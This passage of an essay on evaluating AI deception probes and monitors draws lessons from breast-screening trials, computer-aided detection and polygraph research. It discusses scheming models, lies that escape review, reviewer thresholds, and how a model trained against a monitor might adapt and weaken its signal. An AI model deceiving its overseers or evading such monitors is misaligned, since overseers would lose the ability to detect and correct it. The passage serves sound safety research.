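A test can also look good because the sick people in the study were very sick. David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein drew attention to this problem, now known as spectrum bias, in 1978. Breast density is an example, since dense tissue hides tumours. Mastrianni and colleagues divided women in a Swedish dataset into four density groups. Radiologists caught 82% of cancers in the least dense group and 52% in the densest, with false-alarm rates of 12% and 11%. An AI system's AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.86 between the same groups. Neither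 detector has one hit rate for all women, so its average hit rate depends on who comes to the clinic.

How the cancers in a test set were found matters even more. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that the newest version of one system gave its highest score to 93.5% of cancers that radiologists had detected at screening, but to only 44.5% of interval cancers. The AUC for both kinds together was 0.928. A test set containing only cancers that radiologists had detected would have made the system look more than twice as good as it is at finding the ones they miss.

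Test sets for deception probes often consist of lies that researchers asked for or that another method had already caught, so the hit rates measured on them are more like the 93.5%. Operators most want to know the other figure, the hit rate on lies that nobody catches by reading the transcript. Reporting results separately for each kind of lie helps, but radiologists still have an advantage, because they know that interval cancers exist and can collect them.

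### From the laboratory to the clinic

Most evaluations of radiologists take place in a laboratory, where the radiologists know their decisions won't affect patients. In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) had nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had previously read in the clinic. On average, the radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic and differed less from one another there.

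In another respect the clinic is harder, because disease is rare. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America. Laboratory experiments with ordinary people suggest that rarity itself causes misses. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an experiment in which people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

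Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this on experts at work. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a US hospital. They added them slowly enough to keep the share of cancers at about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognizing a planted case. Six radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in one sitting.

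| Setting | Share with cancer | Misses | False alarms | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | About 1% | 30% | 20% | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Laboratory | 50% | 12% | 27% | 1.8 | −0.3 |

Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six radiologists in the laboratory. Evans and colleagues interpret the result mainly as a change of threshold, as in earlier experiments on visual search. The d' values calculated from their error rates suggest that this may be only part of the explanation. If only the threshold had changed, giving a 20% false-alarm rate at a d' of 1.8, the radiologists would have missed about 17% of the cancers, not 30%. With so few cases, the extra misses could be due to chance, or the radiologists may have searched less thoroughly in the clinic. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than the share of cancers. A fairer test is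 hardly possible, because radiologists would notice if half their patients in the clinic suddenly had cancer.

This effect may well apply to the people who review a probe's alarms, though not to the probe itself, which gives an activation the same score however rare unsafe cases are. For the example monitor with 95% hits and 1% false alarms, at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, just under 1% of the alarms are true, so reviewers would face a queue much like the clinic's. If they missed 30% of the true alarms, they would find 67 of the 100 unsafe conversations in a million. If they missed 12%, they would find 84. Nobody has measured whether reviewers of AI transcripts behave like radiologists, but a security analyst who has dismissed a hundred alarms in a row could easily become quicker to dismiss the next.

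Evans and colleagues suggest making planted cases a routine quality check. This would transfer well to AI monitoring. Adding fifty transcripts known to be unsafe to 10,000 alarms would hardly change the share of alarms that are real, but would give a rough estimate of how many unsafe transcripts the reviewers miss. Planted cases have to look real, which is easier with mammograms of actual cancers than with invented examples of scheming. A language model used as a reviewer might also recognize the planted transcripts as tests.

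### Twenty years of computer-aided detection

Radiology has already been through one wave of automated detectors. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious spots on a mammogram, and the radiologist decides what to do about them. Early laboratory studies measured how many cancers the software marked on selected mammograms, with impressive results. The US Food and Drug Administration approved CAD in 1998. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that radiologists used CAD for fewer than 5% of US screening mammograms in 2001. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payments for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of Medicare patients' screenings. The paper also reports that CAD cost more than 400 million dollars a year.

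By then there were signs that CAD mainly made radiologists readier to call a mammogram suspicious. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read the same 120 cases with and without it. Between 1998 and 2002, seven of 43 US facilities in three states introduced CAD, which allowed a comparison before and after. Lehman and colleagues later analysed 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, including those of 107 radiologists who sometimes used CAD and sometimes didn't. The d' values below follow from the published rates:

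| Comparison | Without CAD: hits, false alarms | d' | With CAD: hits, false alarms | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 radiologists, 120 difficult cases | 32%, 17% | 0.50 | 42%, 24% | 0.51 |
| Seven facilities, before and after | 80.4%, 9.8% | 2.15 | 84.0%, 12.8% | 2.13 |
| Lehman and colleagues, all radiologists | 87.3%, 8.6% | 2.51 | 85.3%, 8.4% | 2.43 |
| Lehman and colleagues, the 107 who read both ways | 89.6%, 10.4% | 2.52 | 83.3%, 9.3% | 2.29 |

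In the first two rows, hits and false alarms both rose and d' stayed almost the same. The hit rate alone would have suggested that CAD helped, but radiologists could have had the same result without CAD by calling back more women. At the seven facilities, biopsies rose by 20%, while the number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20. The increase in the hit rate was not statistically significant, and after adjustment for differences between patients, radiologists and facilities, the AUC was lower with CAD (0.871) than without it (0.919).

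The last row is more worrying, because the same radiologists missed more cancers when they used CAD. Lehman and colleagues cite an earlier finding that radiologists were less likely to call a visible lesion abnormal if the software had left it unmarked. They also warn that their own result comes from a subgroup analysis. The comparisons weren't randomized, so the mammograms read with CAD may have differed from the others in ways that nobody recorded.

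Lehman and colleagues think the laboratory results did not carry over because CAD produces so many false marks. On the most optimistic estimate, CAD would help radiologists find one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and would put 2,000 to 4,000 false marks on those women's mammograms. Radiologists have to dismiss nearly all of these marks to keep recalls at an acceptable level, and this habit makes them likely to dismiss the true one too.

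An internal monitor that highlights suspicious passages for a reviewer is a computer-aided detection (CAD) system. Whether it improves the reviewer's judgments depends only partly on its own AUC. To measure its effect, an operator should have the same reviewers judge known cases with and without the highlights, and compute d' and c for each condition. The test should include unsafe transcripts that the monitor fails to highlight, because the missing highlights could lead reviewers to judge those transcripts safe.

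### What a randomized trial adds

AI systems for mammography have since improved a great deal, and one has been tested in a randomized trial, which CAD had not been when it spread across the United States. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to have their mammograms read in one of two ways. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Sweden. In the other group, an AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious spots. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one read the rest.

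*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results after two years of follow-up. The hit rate was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without, and the false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. In signal detection theory, this is a real improvement because hits rose without more false alarms, which raised d' from 2.8 to 3.0. AI support also reduced radiologists' reading by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

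The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept AI support as no worse than standard reading if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more. The results met that standard but did not show that AI support reduced interval cancers.

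The increase in the hit rate is hard to interpret because the two groups' rates have different denominators. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper, reports that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.0 without. Adding the interval cancers gives totals of about 8.0 and 6.8. Randomization should have given both groups nearly the same number of cancers, so apart from chance, the control group probably had about 1.2 per 1,000 still undetected after two years. If so, standard reading caught 63% of the cancers that AI-supported reading and follow-up could reveal, rather than 74%.

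But some of those extra cancers might never have caused trouble. *Prevalence of incidental breast cancer and precursor lesions in autopsy studies* found 99 cancers or precursors, mostly precursors, in 2,363 autopsies of women who had no known breast disease while alive. If none of the extra cancers in MASAI would have surfaced within two years, AI support raised the hit rate for cancers that would have surfaced in that time from 74% to only 77%. The position paper gives a more favorable interpretation, because most of the extra cancers were small but invasive. Either way, the hit rate depends on which cases count as worth catching, and the same is true for a monitor that flags every small fib by a model.

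An AUC describes how well a score ranks the cases in a test set. MASAI measured how a whole system performed at the real base rate. That system included the score, the thresholds, the rule about who reads what, and how radiologists responded to the marks. The comparison didn't require finding every cancer, because randomization spreads the hidden ones evenly between the groups. But the trial can't show which part of the system produced the benefit, or how it would perform with another threshold or in a country where one radiologist reads each mammogram. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) describes a larger trial that will include nearly 700,000 women over three years. It had begun recruiting by December, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

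An AI company could run such a trial more easily than a hospital. It could randomly assign conversations to two monitoring systems and count the confirmed harms that each missed. MASAI's main comparison was based on 175 interval cancers. If 1 conversation in 10,000 is unsafe and a system catches half of those, collecting 175 missed cases takes about 3.5 million conversations, which a large provider would reach quickly. But the trial only works if someone eventually learns about the misses. When a model helps with fraud or cyberattacks, some misses would surface through complaints or police reports. For scheming, both groups could report zero misses, and nobody would know whether there were none or they had gone undiscovered.

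### When a machine decides what a person sees

In MASAI, a radiologist still looked at every mammogram. Other designs go further and let the machine decide some cases alone. In a rule-out design, a person sees only the cases the machine flags, and a case counts as positive only if the person agrees. In a rule-in design, every case above a high threshold counts as positive without a person's agreement, and the person judges the rest. A probe that passes its alarms to a reviewer is a rule-out system, and a probe that can also block a conversation by itself adds a rule-in step.

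How well either design works depends on whether the machine and the person make their mistakes on the same cases. Mastrianni and colleagues prove that correlation has opposite effects among sick and healthy people. For ruling out, it is best if the two agree about which cancers look suspicious and disagree about which healthy breasts do. For ruling in, it is the other way round. The two monitors combined earlier with AND and OR, which each have 90% hits and 5% false alarms, show why:

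| Errors | Rule out: both must flag | Rule in: either can flag |
|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 81% hits | 99% hits |
| Identical misses | 90% hits | 90% hits |
| Independent false alarms | 0.25% false alarms | 9.75% false alarms |
| Identical false alarms | 5% false alarms | 5% false alarms |

In the Swedish data, conditions were almost perfect for using the AI system to rule out cancer. Its scores correlated with a radiologist's decisions at 0.67 for women with cancer, but only 0.07 for healthy women. Mastrianni and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the system had dismissed about half of the examinations before the radiologist saw them. In each density group, the hit rate would have fallen by at most 0.2 percentage points, and the false-alarm rate by 4 to 7 points.

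A machine can help in this way even if it is worse than the person. In a dataset from Emory University, radiologists had an AUC of 0.85 and the machine only 0.79. Radiologists alone caught 76% of cancers with 23% false alarms, a d' of 1.4. When the machine first dismissed every case below a threshold that gave it a 50% false-alarm rate, the pair caught 70% of cancers with 12% false alarms, a d' of 1.7. If the two had missed cancers independently, they would have caught only 65%.

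These calculations use old records and assume that radiologists keep the same threshold after a machine has removed the easiest cases. Mastrianni and colleagues call this unlikely. A radiologist who knows that the machine flagged every remaining case as suspicious may become more willing to report disease, which would move the pair along its curve. They also point out that for a rare disease, the share of cases ruled out almost equals the machine's correct-rejection rate, so the labour saved is easy to predict even when the effect on radiologists isn't.

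For monitors, the lesson is to measure the correlation between a probe and its reviewer separately on unsafe and harmless cases. The earlier example of a probe and a second stage showed how much shared false alarms hurt performance. Shared misses do less harm in a rule-out system than one might expect, because the system also misses any case that only one of the two flags. But activation probes are most attractive for catching lies that a reviewer can't see in the transcript, and a rule-out system loses this advantage because the probe and the reviewer disagree on those cases. To keep it, an operator would need to let very high probe scores count as alarms on their own, or give the reviewer some way to investigate besides reading.

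### Reviewers with movable thresholds

Reviewers are increasingly language models themselves. A model that judges each transcript separately is not affected by earlier false alarms, but its threshold can move for other reasons. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check restaurant recommendations. Each recommendation either met all of a user's requirements or broke exactly one, and the models always saw customer reviews that revealed any error. The researchers varied only the account of how an AI assistant had supposedly reached its recommendation, from no account to a step-by-step report in which the assistant claimed to have verified the requirement that the bad recommendation broke.

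One might expect the longer reports to fool the checkers. Instead they made the checkers more suspicious. Here a rejection counts as an alarm, and the reviews don't say which restaurant they describe:

| Account shown to the checker | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.4 | −0.9 |
| Short summary | 99% | 50% | 2.3 | −1.1 |
| Detailed steps | 100% | 60% | 2.7 | −1.6 |
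| Detailed steps with a claim of verification | 100% | 60% | 2.7 | −1.6 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the account moves the threshold but does not change the separation. The shift in threshold is well supported. The claim about separation is less certain because, with detailed steps, the checkers missed none of about 285 errors, so d' depends on the correction for extreme rates. Errors that are harder to spot would test this claim better, and Chen and colleagues suggest a test with buried evidence.

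Qwen3-Next-80B wrongly rejected 58% of good recommendations with no account and 96% with the longest one, and its confidence was almost as high when it was wrong as when it was right. The rates for two Claude Opus models rose less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. Some of these errors arose because the reviews didn't name the restaurant, an objection the checker raised in about 60% of the false alarms. Adding the name to each review eliminated that objection and cut Qwen's rate with the longest account from 96% to 65%. But in the three more susceptible models, false alarms still rose as the account became more detailed.

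Assuming half of the recommendations are bad, Chen and colleagues calculate that going from no account to detailed steps is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 15 times as bad as a false alarm. If only 1% were bad, with the same error rates, a miss would have to be about 1,500 times as bad.

A language model that reviews a probe's alarms usually receives more than the transcript, perhaps the monitored model's reasoning, the probe's score or a written explanation of the activations. Any of these could shift the reviewer's threshold, and we can't reliably predict the direction from this experiment, in which accounts arguing for approval led the checkers to reject more. An operator who changes what the reviewer sees should measure its hit rate and false-alarm rate again, on alarms presented exactly as they will be in use.

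## What does polygraph research teach about detecting deception?

Unlike radiologists, polygraph examiners often never learn whether they were right, and people who monitor AI models for deception are in much the same position. Governments have still relied on the polygraph for decades, especially to look for spies. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a National Research Council report for the US government, used signal detection theory to review the evidence. It concluded that polygraph tests about a specific event do much better than chance, but that federal agencies should not rely on them to screen employees.

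### Arousal and recognition

A polygraph records a person's breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating during questioning. Lying can change all of these, but so can fear, anger or anxiety about the test. Sweating also varies so much from person to person that no fixed level separates liars from everyone else.

The comparison question test is meant to address this problem by comparing each person's reactions to two kinds of question. The examiner asks relevant questions about the event, such as "Did you take the file home yesterday?", and comparison questions about vaguer misdeeds, such as whether the person ever stole from someone who trusted them. Before the test, the examiner tries to ensure that everyone will lie in answer to the comparison questions or at least worry about them. In theory, a guilty person reacts more strongly to the relevant questions, and an innocent person reacts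 at least as strongly to the comparison questions. Under a common scoring system, the examiner rates each difference in reaction from −3 to +3 and adds up the ratings. Two cutoffs divide the totals into deceptive, inconclusive and truthful results.

The test works only if innocent people find the comparison questions more worrying than the questions about the crime. But somebody wrongly suspected of murder may well worry more about the question that could send them to prison. Researchers have proposed several theories of why the test should work, but the National Research Council found that nobody had investigated any of them in detail for polygraph tests.

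The concealed information test is designed to detect recognition rather than lying. The examiner asks about a detail that only the culprit should know, such as the colour of the victim's dress, and reads out the true colour among several false ones. In CREST's *The Polygraph*, a podcast debate for security practitioners, the psychologist Aldert Vrij calls this the best polygraph test available. A question typically has six options, so an innocent person has a 1 in 6 chance of reacting most strongly to the true one.

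This lets an examiner calculate the false-alarm rate without testing any innocent people, which is an unusual advantage. With six questions of six options each, the rate is 6.2% if an alarm requires at least three correct reactions and 0.9% if it requires at least four. The calculation assumes that innocent people find every option equally striking and have not read the details in a newspaper.

The hit rate still has to be estimated from experience, and it depends on what culprits notice and remember. Honts, Thurber and Handler (2021), in *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test*, object that the existing field data show many misses and that investigators rarely have suitable details to ask about. Japan is the only country that uses the test widely, and even there examiners carry out about 5,000 tests a year, equivalent to 0.6% of the crimes investigated there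 in 2018.

An evaluator could try something similar on an AI model by comparing its activations for a true detail with those for invented ones. But the evaluator would have to know the true detail already. Someone looking for unknown schemes has no such detail to test, and neither does an agency looking for unknown spies.

### What 57 studies found

The committee found 217 reports of 194 separate studies and set six minimum standards. A study had to describe its procedure well enough for others to repeat it, establish the truth independently, include both guilty and innocent people, and give enough data to estimate accuracy. The people scoring the charts had to be unaware of who was guilty, and experiments had to assign participants to groups properly. Only 57 studies met these standards and had usable data. All 57 concerned specific incidents, and most staged a mock crime.

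Polygraph studies usually report the percentage of correct results, a measure the National Research Council rejected. This percentage changes with the threshold, the base rate and how often the examiner calls a result inconclusive. An examiner who tests 100 people, calls 50 results inconclusive and gets 45 of the other 50 right can claim 90% accuracy, although only 45 of the 100 people received a correct result. In nine data sets from the US Department of Defense's polygraph institute, the share of inconclusive results ranged from 0 to 50%.

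Instead, the committee used the area under the ROC curve, which it called the accuracy index. It could estimate a curve because a polygraph test has three possible results: pass, fail and inconclusive. Counting inconclusive results as passes gives one point on the curve, and counting them as failures gives a second point with more hits and more false alarms.

The laboratory studies provided 52 data sets from 3,099 examinations. The National Research Council reports that their median AUC was 0.86, with the middle half between 0.81 and 0.91. Seven field studies, with 582 tests from real investigations, had a median of 0.89. Concealed information tests had a slightly higher median than comparison question tests (0.88 versus 0.85), but the difference was not statistically significant.

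If guilty and innocent people's scores have equal spreads, an AUC of 0.86 corresponds to a d' of about 1.5. Such a test catches 60% of liars at a false-alarm rate of 10%, and only 21% at 1%. The actual studies with false-alarm rates near 10% had hit rates from 43% to 100%. The median study had 48 participants, so chance explains some of that range. If half of them were guilty and the true hit rate was 60%, the measured hit rate would have a standard error of 10 percentage points, which could account for the 43% but hardly for the 100%.

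People often misread these AUCs as percentages of correct results. In the CREST debate, Don Grubin, a forensic psychiatrist who supports polygraph testing of sex offenders, says the committee reported 80–90% accuracy for single-issue tests. If the scores of truthful and deceptive people have equal spreads and the threshold is halfway between the two means, AUCs of 0.81 and 0.91 correspond to 73% and 83% correct.

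Examiners also differ in where they set their thresholds. In a 1981 experiment by Szucko and Kleinmuntz, six interpreters read the same 30 charts and rated, on an eight-point scale, how confident they were that each person was guilty. If all six had used the same cutoff on that scale, their false-alarm rates would have ranged from 27% to 76%. The National Research Council found that government agencies showed little awareness that a threshold is a policy choice. Some practitioners may have resisted the idea because it made the polygraph sound less scientific.

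### Why real accuracy is probably lower

The committee believed that both kinds of study overestimated accuracy in real investigations. Laboratory studies used clear-cut lies, careful procedures and participants who had little to lose. Higher stakes might make guilty people react more strongly, which would improve the test, but they might also frighten innocent people into reacting like guilty ones. The evidence was too weak to show whether higher stakes improve or reduce accuracy. But medical tests seldom do as well in general use as in their first evaluations, and the committee expected the same of the polygraph.

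Examiners in the field usually know something about the case before they start. Vrij argues that an examiner who expects guilt puts more emphasis on the relevant questions and so makes the person more likely to fail. This is plausible, but the National Research Council found little direct evidence for it. In one study, expectations changed how examiners scored charts that had earlier been inconclusive, but not how they scored clearer charts. Another study, with only 28 examinations, found no effect.

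Polygraph research also had a conflict of interest, because the agencies that funded most of it relied on the polygraph themselves. The defence institute that sponsored studies also trained examiners. The National Research Council heard reports of suppressed findings but did not investigate them, and two agencies failed to supply unclassified studies it had requested. It found little difference in accuracy between studies with different funding sources, although these were often hard to separate. Much of the research on probes likewise comes from companies that build the models or the monitors.

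### When confessions decide who was guilty

In field studies, researchers often rely on confessions to establish who was guilty, which skews the sample. Examiners press suspects harder after a failed test, and a suspect who believes in the polygraph may then give up and confess. Guilty people who fail are therefore more likely to confess than guilty people who pass, and the study leaves out those who never confess.

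The National Research Council gives an example with 300 guilty suspects, of whom 200 fail the test and 100 pass. If 30% of those who fail confess, and 10% of those who pass do, a study of confessed suspects will contain 60 who failed and 10 who passed. The measured hit rate is 60 out of 70, or 86%, although the true rate is 67%.

In general, if the true hit rate is *h* and a guilty person is *k* times as likely to confess after failing as after passing,

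measured hit rate = *kh* / (*kh* + 1 − *h*)

A test that catches only half of all guilty suspects appears to catch 75% of them when *k* is 3 and 91% when *k* is 10.

The committee cites psychologist William Iacono's 1991 discussion of this bias. In an extreme case, the bias can make a coin toss appear to be right every time. An examiner could "test" the suspects in a crime one at a time by tossing a coin, then interrogate the first who fails. If that person is guilty and confesses, the study gains one guilty person who failed, and the confession clears any suspects who passed earlier. If the person is innocent and doesn't confess, the crime remains unsolved and the case never enters the study.

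This resembles the verification bias that radiologists face, except that here the alarm also helps produce the evidence. Evaluators of probes would introduce the same bias if they questioned a model more thoroughly after an alarm and then counted only the lies they confirmed.

Confessions can also change what counts as a hit. Among the first 2,000 people in a screening programme at the US Department of Energy, 85 had results that required further testing. All 85 admitted to minor security breaches, and some officials took this as proof that the programme was highly accurate. But officials had told the National Research Council that the programme was meant to find serious breaches, in which case all 85 were false alarms unless someone was hiding something worse. If minor breaches count, everyone who passed despite having committed one was a miss, and several people told the council that almost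 everyone with a security clearance had committed at least one. To show that the polygraph had found anything, the department would have needed to interrogate people who passed as intensively as it interrogated the 85.

A study of the department's screening test reported an AUC of 0.90, but its procedure favoured the test. When honest participants failed, examiners looked for innocent explanations for their reactions and removed some of these people from the results. Nobody looked for similar reasons to remove the liars who failed.

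### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

To show what screening would involve, the National Research Council imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a test with an AUC of 0.90. It considered this AUC higher than a real polygraph could be expected to reach. For comparison, it applied the same test to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty:

| Hit rate | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Share of failing employees who are spies | Share of failing suspects who are guilty |
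|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 1,598 | 0.5% | 83% |
| 50% | 5 | 340 | 1.4% | 94% |
| 20% | 2 | 39 | 4.9% | 98% |

The test has a d' of about 1.8 in every row, and only the base rate differs between employees and suspects. With the strictest threshold, the test classifies 99.5% of the employees correctly but passes eight of the ten spies. Declaring every employee loyal without a test would be correct for 99.9% of them.

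Passing the test is also weak evidence that someone is not a spy. If one employee in 1,000 is a spy, the figure among those who pass is one in 1,245 at the threshold that fails the fewest people, and about one in 4,200 at the threshold that fails the most. Yet the National Research Council found that many officials regarded anyone who passed as cleared. After the arrest of Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who had spied for years, the bureau tested about 700 of its staff, and fewer than 1% had unresolved results. The council's committee thought that most serious spies would pass a programme with so few failures.

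Besides the low base rate, another reason to reject screening was that its questions are general. An investigator can ask about a particular file or victim, but someone screening for spies has to ask whether an employee has ever revealed secrets to an unauthorized person. One employee may react because they once carried a report outside without wrapping it properly, while another may not think of such a lapse. Screening questions are also more like the comparison questions, which probably makes reactions to the two harder to tell apart. In several simulations of screening, examiners could tell which people had lied but not which of their answers were lies, so a follow-up could easily focus on the wrong topic.

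Doctors often use imperfect screening tests too, but they usually have a more accurate test for people who fail, whereas no such test exists for spies. The National Research Council therefore advised that if agencies used polygraph screening at all, a failed test should lead only to a detailed investigation, never directly to dismissal or other action against the employee. Its chairman, the statistician Stephen Fienberg, called the polygraph a "blunt instrument" in the National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002).

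Although John Swets was a member, the committee advised against using a numerical cost-benefit analysis to set polygraph policy. It saw no scientific way to weigh the morale of laboratory staff against a small extra chance of catching a spy. But any choice of threshold still implies a weighting. In the committee's table, raising the hit rate from 20% to 80% catches six more spies and causes 1,559 more loyal employees to fail the test, or about 260 for each additional spy caught.

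### The dispute since 2003

Supporters of the polygraph dispute the committee's verdict, arguing that newer studies show an accuracy of 90% or more for the comparison question test and that the committee's own analysis supports this figure. Iacono and Ben-Shakhar (2019) replied in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* that these supporters had misrepresented the analysis, that the quality of research had changed little in 15 years, and that the test's error rate was still unknown.

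Honts and colleagues responded with a meta-analysis of 138 datasets on the comparison question test. They found a correlation of 0.69 between actual guilt and the test result, counting inconclusive results as halfway between deceptive and truthful. With equal numbers of guilty and innocent people, equal error rates and no inconclusive results, this would correspond to about 84.5% hits and 15.5% false alarms. The d' would then be 2.0, compared with 1.5 for the committee's median laboratory study.

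Honts and colleagues also found that the test did better when participants were more motivated, and they found no sign that journals had published only favourable studies. Both findings are evidence against dismissing laboratory results. But they deliberately included studies that earlier reviewers had considered substandard, and combining studies doesn't remove an error they share. They dismiss Iacono's argument about confessions, saying that he treats a thought experiment as evidence. His argument doesn't prove that any particular study is wrong, but it does show that a poor test can have a high hit rate among people who confessed. Honts and colleagues acknowledge that field research has limitations and that problems in the profession lower accuracy in practice.

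The dispute matters a great deal to a criminal suspect but much less for screening. With an AUC of 0.86 and a threshold halfway between the two means, an innocent suspect has a 22% chance of failing, compared with 10% if the test is right 90% of the time. In screening, even a test with 90% hits and 10% false alarms would fail 999 loyal employees along with nine of the ten spies.

### Deterrence and confessions

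Many defenders of polygraph screening care less about its accuracy than about its effect on behavior. Someone who expects a test may not apply for a sensitive job, may decide against stealing secrets, or may confess before the test starts. These effects depend on people believing that the polygraph works, just as a burglar alarm sticker can deter burglars from a house that has no alarm.

The best evidence for this effect comes from studies in which experimenters connect people to an impressive but fake machine and tell them it is a lie detector. In one study, students secretly received information in advance about how to answer a test. Of the 20 students connected to the fake machine, 13 admitted this, compared with one of the 20 who were questioned without the machine. The National Research Council concluded that confessions can show that a polygraph is useful without showing that it is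 accurate.

The evidence on deterrence was mostly anecdotal. John Walker, a US Navy officer who spied for the Soviet Union, reportedly had instructions from his handlers to refuse any promotion that required a polygraph test. If the story is true, the polygraph influenced where he spied but did not stop him. Polygraph testing may also lead honest people to avoid a job or resign for fear of a false alarm. And if the people in charge believe in the polygraph too, they may neglect other precautions.

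Britain has since tested the idea on sex offenders released from prison. Grubin told the CREST audience about a study of volunteers, which found that areas using the polygraph got about five times as many new disclosures relevant to managing the offenders as areas that didn't. Testing became mandatory for some offenders nationwide in 2014. Vrij accepts that the polygraph leads to more disclosures, but says it has had no effect on reoffending. He also points out that the polygraph always comes after the other interviews, and the last step tends to produce something new whatever it is. A fairer comparison would give the other group an equally thorough final interview without a polygraph.

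AI evaluators should be similarly careful with a model's confessions. If a model admits to lying after an evaluator says that a probe has caught it, the admission may be true, but it is not evidence that the probe works. To test the probe, the evaluator could make the same accusation about randomly chosen conversations and compare how many of the admissions turn out to be true in each group.

### People who adapt to the test

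Signal detection theory normally assumes that the two distributions of scores do not change in response to the detector. This assumption is reasonable when screening for tumours, but it may fail in a polygraph test, because a spy who expects the test has every reason to try to pass it.

Experiments suggest that people can sometimes deliberately lower the polygraph's hit rate, but most of this evidence comes from one group of researchers and from mock crimes. The National Research Council could not tell how well highly motivated and trained people would do. It was also unclear how reliably examiners could recognize such efforts. Innocent people may also try to influence the result because they fear a false alarm, and this sometimes makes them look more deceptive.

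Even a few people who adapt can make a measured hit rate misleading. Suppose that five of the ten spies in the committee's example learn to produce the same scores as loyal employees. At the threshold with an 80% hit rate, each of these five has only a 16% chance of failing, so the overall hit rate drops to 48%. An evaluation that tested only people who had not adapted would still give a hit rate of 80%. The spies who adapt are also likely to be the best trained, and may do the most damage.

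There is a parallel concern that training an AI model against a monitor could weaken the signal that the monitor reads.

### Probes compared with polygraphs

A probe has much better access to its subject than a polygraph does. A polygraph measures distant effects of brain activity, such as sweating, whereas a probe reads the numbers a model uses to produce its answer. Researchers can also change those numbers and observe the effect on the answer, which no polygraph examiner can do with a person's brain activity.

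Tests on AI models are also easier to repeat. Vrij says even leading supporters of the comparison question test warn against testing the same person repeatedly, because people learn how the test works. An evaluator can restart a model from the same state a thousand times and change one word in each run, and the model won't remember earlier runs. Experiments can also be much larger. The committee's 52 laboratory datasets, collected over decades, contained 3,099 examinations, while Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their deception probes on more than 163,000 transcripts.

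AI companies can run experiments that polygraph researchers could only propose. The National Research Council suggested giving some examiners a chart recorded from a different person, to find out how much the real chart contributed beyond the interview, but it found no field experiments of any kind on the polygraph's validity. An AI company could easily do the equivalent by giving half of its reviewers probe scores from other conversations. If those reviewers judged cases with known answers as accurately as the rest did, the real scores would be adding nothing to the other reviewers' accuracy.

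Probes share the polygraph's main scientific weakness, which is that the theory linking lying to the measured signal is weak. The National Research Council argued that good results on known cases are not enough when the real targets, such as spies, are not available for testing. Confidence must then also rest on a theory of why lying produces the signal, what else can produce it, and when it might be absent. For example, airport staff can expect an X-ray machine to reveal an unfamiliar weapon because they know how different materials appear in an X-ray image.

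No comparable theory explains what a deception probe measures. Most of the lies used to train and test probes are staged, like the mock crimes in polygraph studies. Natarajan and colleagues' standard probe did very well on one kind of deception and worse than chance on another, and nobody can yet reliably predict such failures from a probe's training data. Polygraph researchers made little progress toward a theory in nearly a century. Researchers who study AI models have far better tools for developing one, but until they succeed, a probe's hit rate on prompted lies is weak evidence of how well it would detect a model that schemes on its own.
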